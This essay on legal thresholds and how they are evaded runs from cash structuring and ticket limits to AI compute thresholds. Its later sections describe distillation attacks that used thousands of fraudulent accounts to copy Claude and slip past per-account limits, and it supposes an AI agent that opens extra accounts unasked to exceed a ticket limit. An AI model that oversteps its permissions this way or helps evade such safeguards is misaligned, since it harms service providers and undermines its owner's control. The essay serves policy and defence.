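In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque without reporting it. It lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. Since the banks also had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, he bought each cheque at a different bank and kept each below that amount.

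Adding up by control would not have caught Ratzlaf, because no bank saw more than a small part of the money. Congress had created the offence of structuring for such cases in 1986. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, several appeals courts had not considered this kind of splitting a crime. The offence depends on the reason for dividing the money rather than on the amounts. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to people who act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules.

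A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalties at the time applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that this required proof that Ratzlaf knew splitting was illegal. Knowing about the bank reports and wanting to avoid them was not enough.

The majority pointed out that people can have harmless reasons to split a transaction. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of $19,000 once, hoping to avoid a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. The Court also cited a tax of two cents on cheques of $20 or more, which people had legally avoided by writing two cheques for $10.

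The government had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted went back to court. Within nine months, Congress removed the willfulness requirement. Since September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report. The Court's shopkeeper would therefore commit a crime today, even if she earned the money honestly and did not know that splitting it is illegal.

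*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax, concluded that the IRS had enforced the law mainly against people with lawful income and had compromised the rights of some of them. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that the money was lawful in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where its source was clear. Many of these people may well have meant to avoid a report, which is all the offence requires. But the seizures were meant to break up criminal enterprises, and enforcing a law against avoiding reports is a poor way to find them.

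A higher threshold would spare some honest people. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July on calls to raise it, and the U.S. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act* would set it at $30,000. The shopkeeper could then deposit her $19,000 in one visit without a report. However, splitting would also become easier, since a criminal with $300,000 would need only ten deposits to avoid a report instead of 30.

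### Bans on getting round a limit

The law can instead prohibit getting round a limit, whatever the person's motive. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans circumventing the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their posted limits. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, under the Act. The FTC alleged that the company had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a single Taylor Swift concert, for which Ticketmaster had set a limit of six.

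Despite the Act's name, a buyer can break it without using a bot. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that the buyer knew the law, which avoids the difficulty in Ratzlaf's case. This is fairer than it sounds, because a posted limit of six tickets is much harder to overlook than a bank's reporting duty.

A penalty adds to the cost of splitting. If p is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty, splitting pays when

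(n − 1) × c + p × F < K

A large penalty does little to deter splitting if enforcement is rare. Suppose a broker needs 45 extra accounts at $10 each, or $450 in total, to buy 267 tickets over the limit. At $100 per ticket, the broker makes $26,700 before paying for the accounts and any penalty. With a 1% chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $10,450, so splitting is still profitable. With a 3% chance, the expected cost rises to $30,450 and the broker would lose money on average.

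The Act also depends on ticket sellers, because it protects only the limits they post and enforce. In September 2025 the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. If that is true, Ticketmaster had much the same conflict of interest as Credit Suisse, which kept raising Archegos's limits to retain Archegos as a client.

The thresholds in the EU's Digital Markets Act depend partly on how many users each of a company's services has. Article 13 forbids companies to divide a service "in order to circumvent" those thresholds, and adds that doing so does not prevent the European Commission from designating the company as a gatekeeper. The second provision matters more than the ban, because the Commission can count the divided service's users together without waiting for a fine to change the company's behaviour.

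Proving why a company reorganised would still be hard, but the Commission sometimes doesn't need to. In 2023 Apple argued that its web browser, Safari, was three separate browsers, for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version passed the thresholds. The Commission decided that people use all three for the same purpose and counted them as one service, so it didn't have to show that Apple had divided anything to stay under the thresholds.

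### Models built from other models

Although dividing a training run is expensive, developers can sometimes build on an earlier one cheaply. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes ways to count the earlier work toward a threshold. The paper was written partly about Executive Order 14110, before the order was revoked, but its proposals could apply to other compute thresholds.

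For fine-tuning, one proposal would count the extra training only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one stage or several. This threshold is based on published experiments in which a model's error varied by about 1% by chance, so a 2% improvement is large enough to be statistically significant. Error in those experiments was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more.

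The 15% line would keep hobbyists out, but it could also miss important changes. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite research in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute greatly improved a model's performance on particular tasks. The 15% line would, however, narrow the gap described earlier under Europe's one-third rule for modifiers, in which a second company's training takes a model over 10²⁵ operations without making that company a provider. The gap would begin at an original total of about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, rather than 7.5 × 10²⁴.

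For distilled models, they suggest two remedies. A law could cover any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or it could set the threshold for students ten times lower, at 10²⁴ in Europe. The factor of ten seems too high as a general rule. Much of the evidence for it concerns how much smaller a student is than its teacher, and a smaller student is often weaker too. In the experiment they cite that compares models of equal performance, distillation saved 60% of the compute, which would justify a threshold only 2.5 times lower. Covering the students of large teachers avoids choosing a factor, but the regulator would need to know which model was the teacher.

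Developers can also split activity by moving computation from training to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute on each request can replace about 99% of the training compute. They would convert this extra inference compute into its training equivalent, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could count as one trained with 10²⁶. This is reasonable in principle, but the customer may decide how long the model works on a request, which the developer can't know in advance.

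Even a perfect count may not identify who should be responsible. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁴ operations, and five others in turn each add 7 × 10²³. The total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵, crossing the European threshold during the last company's work. That company did less than 7% of the training, while the first did two thirds of it and stayed below the threshold. Each company could pass on a running total with the model, but legislators would still have to decide which of them owes the safety duties.

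### Copying a model through many accounts

A company can also build on a model it doesn't own by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese developers had done this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

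The average is about 670 exchanges per account. Under the token bucket described earlier, which allows 100 requests at once and ten a minute after that, one account would need more than three years to send 16 million requests, while 24,000 accounts splitting them evenly would need less than an hour. A limit on each account offers almost no protection if accounts are easy to replace.

Rules applied to each request separately don't work either. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might also do. The campaigns were detectable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times. This strongly supports premises 1 and 2, because no single request was harmful.

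The numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day from over 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some accounts in these networks also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a test based only on shared accounts would have counted three rival companies as one.

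These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the developers it accuses and campaigns for export controls against China. Outsiders can't easily check its attributions. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a similar attempt to copy its own models in September, so the general problem is probably real. Anthropic argues that the copies are dangerous because they lack the original's safeguards. The copying also takes business from Anthropic, so it has a commercial reason to act that a company may not have when its model is used to write scam emails.

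Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together instead of one by one. In October 2026, it reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new methods seemed to have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. If the cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain. The upper figure is almost as large as the total that alarmed the company in February.

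### What the law could add

No American statute seems to be aimed at splitting requests to an AI service. The structuring offence covers cash, and the BOTS Act covers tickets. Opening false accounts breaks a service's terms, and using stolen payment cards is illegal, but neither rule depends on the total number of requests.

Two bills in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), would change this for closed models with American owners. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House bill would require the government to assess copying campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign business that knowingly supplies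 accounts for such copying. Targeting suppliers is sensible because one network can serve many copiers, and closing it would raise the price of an account for all of them.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. If officials only count requests, a university that sends a model 200,000 automated questions to test it for bias might look much like someone copying it. The number of false identities is a better sign of copying, as it is of spamming, because the university can use one account in its own name.

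Sanctions also need a test of common control. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes an American export rule that extends restrictions on a listed company to any business it owns at least half of. The government had suspended the rule until November 2026. A clear percentage is easy to apply, but a company could avoid it by keeping its stake at 49%. Officials also have to find out who owns each business. Anthropic reports that MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company that did not disclose the connection.

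Identity checks would make accounts more expensive. If each false identity cost $20, 24,000 of them would cost $480,000, far less than the $14 million a developer might otherwise spend on training. At $1,000 each, they would cost $24 million, and copying would no longer save money. So only strict checks would deter a large company, but applying them to everyone would burden millions of honest customers. Anthropic instead requires proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse. But copiers sometimes use credentials stolen from real customers, whose identity would pass any check.

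A service can also apply one limit to all accounts that pay with the same card or send their requests through the same reseller, as Google does with the subdomains of one domain. This would restrict an honest reseller with 5,000 small customers too, unless the reseller tells the service which customer sent each request.

Splitting activity across accounts does not avoid a flat charge per request. At a cent a request, a million requests cost $10,000 whether they come from one account or 24,000. Copiers already pay for their requests, unless they use stolen cards, so the ordinary price is evidently too low to stop them. A price high enough to stop them would also drive away most other customers.

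### Agents with many identities

AI agents make it easy to add identities in settings where each one once needed a real person behind it. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 4,700 invented personas on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks the personas talked to at least 25,000 users, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the messages. Each persona averaged around 36 of those messages a day, which would be unremarkable for a real person, so a limit on each profile would have had little effect. A limit on the studio's total activity could have stopped the scheme early.

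Adding up activity by who controls it would suit this case, because one studio ran all the profiles. It is less clear who could have added it up. Users saw one profile at a time, and the studio had designed its apps so that they would look unrelated to each other in the app stores' eyes. The model's developer was in the best position to do it, but the studio sent its requests through rotating accounts and used other companies' models for some of the work.

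Tests of intent work less well for agents. Suppose an agent's owner tells it to buy 20 concert tickets, but the limit is six per account. Without asking, the agent opens three more accounts and buys five tickets with each of the four. The owner did not intend to evade the limit, and a court may be reluctant to find that software had an intent of its own. A law modelled on the structuring offence might therefore apply to nobody. The BOTS Act looks more promising because it prohibits the circumvention itself, though a court would still have to decide whether the owner or the agent's developer had circumvented the limit.

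Legislators could settle this by making owners responsible for the combined activity of all their agents' accounts, regardless of the instructions they gave. The owner identification number suggested earlier would let a ticket seller add up an owner's purchases, but only across registered agents, and the worst offenders have the most reason not to register theirs.

An organisation that can't tell who is behind each account can still limit the total it accepts from everyone. The review office in the earlier example could accept only 500 filings a day, the most it can read. This would protect its staff, but if one person's agents submit the first 450, everyone else has to compete for the remaining 50.

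## Sharp lines, sliding scales and updating the number

A company that can't divide its activity can still avoid a threshold by stopping just short of it. Its incentive to do so depends on how much changes at the threshold.

Economists use the word "notch" for a point where one more unit brings a jump in cost. Suppose a law requires audits and safety staff costing $2 million a year from any developer with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer with exactly $500 million pays nothing, but its next dollar of sales costs it $2 million. If it keeps ten cents of profit from each dollar, it needs another $20 million of sales to get the money back. A developer that could sell $510 million is better off stopping at $500 million, because the extra sales would bring in only $1 million of profit. One that could sell $600 million would cross the line, because its extra $10 million of profit would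 more than cover the cost.

If many firms reason this way, unusually many should fall just below the line and unusually few just above it. Economists call this excess below the line bunching, and they use it to estimate how much firms want to avoid a rule.

### Firms that stop at 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, form a health and safety committee and share profits with staff, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. They found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49.

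The number of firms with n employees is usually proportional to n^(−β), which gives a straight downward line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The French line bulges from about 46 to 49 employees, dips, and then continues lower down at the same slope. A fixed cost of reaching 50 would explain the bulge and the dip. The lower line suggests that the duties also add to the cost of each worker, so that even large firms employ fewer people. From the size of the drop, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures depend heavily on their economic model, but the spike at 49 is visible in the raw data.

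British businesses must register for value added tax (VAT) once their yearly sales pass a threshold, and charge it on all their taxable sales. With a threshold of £90,000 and a 20% tax, a hairdresser who crosses the threshold without raising her prices owes about £15,000, less the VAT on her supplies. In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues linked VAT and corporation tax records from 2004 to 2014 and found that firms bunched below the threshold. But almost half of the firms below it had registered voluntarily. Registered firms can reclaim the VAT on their purchases, and business customers can usually reclaim the VAT they are charged. An earlier version of the paper, Liu and Lockwood (2016), found more bunching among firms that sell mainly to consumers and more voluntary registration among firms that buy a lot of supplies. Crossing the same threshold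 can therefore be expensive for some firms and harmless to others. An AI developer that sells to banks might similarly welcome an audit that reassures its customers.

In the United States, a company's public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies with a float of at least $75 million had to pay an outside auditor to vouch for their financial controls. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, sorted floats from annual reports for 1993 to 2015 into bands $1 million wide, then fitted a smooth curve to the bands further from the $75 million threshold to estimate how many companies to expect near it. Before the Act, companies did not detectably bunch just below the threshold. From 2003 to 2015, there were 151 more yearly observations between $66 million and $75 million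 than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010.

Dharmapala doubts that the audit rules are very burdensome, but acknowledges that weak bunching could also mean that companies find it costly to reduce their float. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) found bunching at $25 million and $700 million as well as at $75 million. They estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median company 4.1% of its market value (4.3% in a later version, according to Columbia Business School). To convert bunching into dollars, they had to assume how much carrying too much debt hurts a company. Together, the studies are good evidence that some companies respond to a threshold, but much weaker evidence of what the duties cost.

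### Real changes and reported ones

A firm can get below a line by shrinking, by rearranging its finances or by reporting a smaller number. Ewens and colleagues found that companies mainly replaced shares with debt and left their operations alone. Accounting studies that Dharmapala cites found that some companies cut investment, released bad news in the quarter when the float is measured, or classed more of their shareholders as insiders. Liu and Lockwood found suggestive evidence that some British firms under-reported their sales.

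The French spike may also partly reflect how firms report their employee numbers. It shows up less clearly in payroll declarations than in tax returns, though the two sources count employees on different dates.

An AI developer that trains a slightly smaller model to avoid a threshold gives up very little. Under the illustrative scaling law used earlier, cutting a run from 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations to just under 10²⁵ raises the model's avoidable error by about 0.24%. The smaller model is also about as dangerous as the larger one. A developer that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations but reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ does more damage to the rule, because a model well above the threshold is then left uncovered.

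Nobody appears to have demonstrated bunching among AI developers, and it would be hard to see even if it were common, because there are too few models. If ten were expected just below 10²⁵, a 13% excess would be about one extra model, and chance could easily add or remove three. Errors in measuring compute would also spread out any spike. In a simulation by Garicano and colleagues, raising the typical measurement error from about 15% to about 50% made the effect of the French rule almost impossible to see. Europe allows developers an error of 30%, and outsiders' estimates are probably rougher. Training runs also grow so quickly that there is no stable pattern from before the rules to compare with.

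Anthropic's frontier models below 10²⁶ operations could be a sign that the company is avoiding the American threshold or that it has become more efficient. Exact totals would help distinguish the two, since several models at 9.9 × 10²⁵ would suggest avoidance much more strongly than models scattered between 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

Two developers that use 0.99 × 10²⁵ and 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations have nearly the same model but very different duties. The law professor Adam Kolber calls laws with such thresholds "bumpy", because a small change in the facts sometimes has a dramatic legal effect and sometimes has none. In a smooth law, a gradual change in the facts has a gradual effect.

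Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, argues that the leading theories of punishment are smooth, meaning that slightly worse conduct should ordinarily bring a slightly heavier sentence. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that legislators and juries often have little information about where a line belongs. If they misplace it slightly, a smooth law treats people slightly wrongly, but a bumpy one can add decades to a prison sentence. Accident law has already become smoother in one respect. In many places, an injured person who was even a little careless used to get nothing, but most American states now reduce the payment according to their share of the fault.

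This argument is strong for compute thresholds, because nobody knows whether danger begins at 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or somewhere else. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, make a similar case for taxes and consider sliding scales practical in many areas.

The usual reply is that sharp lines are easy to apply and predict. Kolber accepts this in some cases. American police generally need no warrant to arrest someone in public for a felony, and they can apply that line more easily than a scale of seriousness. In the Institute for Law and AI's comments to California's expert group, Arnold and Bernardo concede that setting a speed limit at 65 miles an hour instead of 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but they still consider thresholds necessary.

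A sharp line can also work with less accurate measurement. With a 30% error in its estimate, a developer at 10²⁴ operations is still below the European threshold, and one at 10²⁷ is still above it. If developers were charged for every operation, the same error would change both bills. A sliding scale reduces the effect of each mistake but gives every developer a reason to dispute the count, while under a sharp line only the few developers near it have a reason to.

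### Ways to soften a line

Legislators can divide one large jump into several small ones. If the $2 million of duties in the first example came in four equal parts, at $500 million, $600 million, $700 million and $800 million of revenue, each step would cost $500,000. A developer would then need $5 million of extra sales, instead of $20 million, to make crossing a step worthwhile. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something like this for outside audits. It describes four levels of assurance, and recommends the first for frontier AI generally and the second, which is more demanding, as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

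Steps tend to accumulate, however. Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) describes five overlapping categories of American public company, each with its own thresholds. In May 2026, the SEC proposed to simplify them. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), only companies with a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years would need the auditor's report on financial controls. The new system would be easier to understand, but it would leave one large notch at $2 billion.

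A charge on only the excess removes the jump. If developers paid 1% of their revenue above $500 million, one with $501 million would owe $10,000, and the bill would reach $2 million only at $700 million. This works well for fees that pay for a regulator, but less well for safety duties such as appointing a security team or publishing a safety framework, which a developer can't do in proportion to its revenue. A rule could still increase the amount of testing gradually, for example by requiring more hours of attempted hacking for larger models.

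Regulators can also average over time, as the Digital Services Act does with monthly users. The SEC now measures the float on a single day. A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework* explains that the proposal would use the average share price over ten trading days and change a company's status only after two consecutive years on the other side of the line. A company would then gain much less by timing bad news to lower its float. But averaging doesn't help a company whose size is steady and just above the line. Nor does it help with the training compute of a single model, which can only rise.

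Combining two metrics in a rule changes which cases are misclassified. Under the SEC's existing test, a company is a "smaller reporting company" if its float is below $250 million, *or* if its revenue is below $100 million *and* its float is below $700 million.

Suppose there are 100 AI developers, ten of them dangerous. A compute test covers seven dangerous developers and 20 harmless ones, while a spending test covers six dangerous developers and 15 harmless ones. Five dangerous and five harmless developers meet both tests.

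| Who is covered | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Those above the compute line | 3 | 20 |
| Those above the spending line | 4 | 15 |
| Those above both ("and") | 5 | 5 |
| Those above at least one ("or") | 2 | 30 |

Moving from "and" to "or" covers 28 more developers, three of them dangerous. If the duties cost each developer $1 million, that comes to about $9.3 million for each additional dangerous developer, which seems cheap if the danger is a catastrophe but expensive if it is a few misleading advertisements. The duties are also harder to avoid under "or", because a developer has to get below both lines. Under "and", it needs to get below only one and will choose whichever is cheaper.

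A threshold can also trigger an individual assessment, as Europe's rebuttable presumption partly does. If crossing the line led only to a $50,000 test, the developer in the first example would need $500,000 of extra sales to justify crossing, not $20 million. Few companies would reorganise to avoid the test. But the assessment takes time and judgement, and the test needs a pass mark, which is another sharp line, so a developer might try to make its model score just below it.

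### Who may change the number

Any of these designs can go out of date. A dollar threshold covers more companies as prices rise, and a compute threshold can drift in both directions at once, as described earlier.

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that the AI Act gives it. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, as estimated earlier, it falls by about a fifth in three months. The procedure is therefore fast enough, though the Commission also needs time to prepare a proposal.

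California's procedure is slower because only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review them every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes. If the department recommended a change in January 2027 and a new law took effect a year later, an ability that first required 10²⁶ operations would by then require about 4 × 10²⁵.

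Without a scheduled review, a legislature may never return to the subject. Arnold and Bernardo point out that the final draft of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, provided only for inflation adjustments. These would have kept its dollar figures current but would not have accounted for better algorithms. Legislators can move quickly when they want to. New York's rewrote the RAISE Act's thresholds before the law took effect, but the same rewrite dropped the provision on distilled models.

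Giving an agency the power to change a number doesn't ensure that it will. The SEC's $700 million threshold has not risen since 2005, according to A&O Shearman, although prices have risen by more than half. By April 2026, the European Commission had not committed to updating its compute threshold either. Requiring an agency to review the number on a fixed date, and to publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged, would make inaction harder.

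Frequent changes cause problems too. The developer with 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations. If officials revised the threshold every quarter, as a Californian bill proposes for its compute caps, the developer could face three changes during one training run. Applying each new number only to runs that start after a notice period would solve most of this problem. Newly discovered dangers should be an exception, because they may not leave time for notice.

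The power to update also creates a risk of capture, where an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Raising one number could free a developer from all its duties and draw much less attention than repealing the law. Officials would also rely on developers for much of their evidence. Legislatures can be lobbied too, but they usually have to vote in public. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause that limits future changes, for example to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. They also want the agency to have its own expertise and to consult the public. These safeguards seem worth a few months' delay, but probably not the year or more that a new statute can take.

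A formula would leave officials less discretion. A law could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known training run, so it would rise automatically as developers built bigger models. But the rising threshold would eventually exempt new models that can help someone make a weapon, and the existence of larger models doesn't make those models safe.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold. This matters more for compute than for most metrics, because training compute doesn't measure what a model gains from inference, wherever the threshold is set. An agency that can only move the threshold, say from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, could keep it up to date and still miss models that gain capability from inference.
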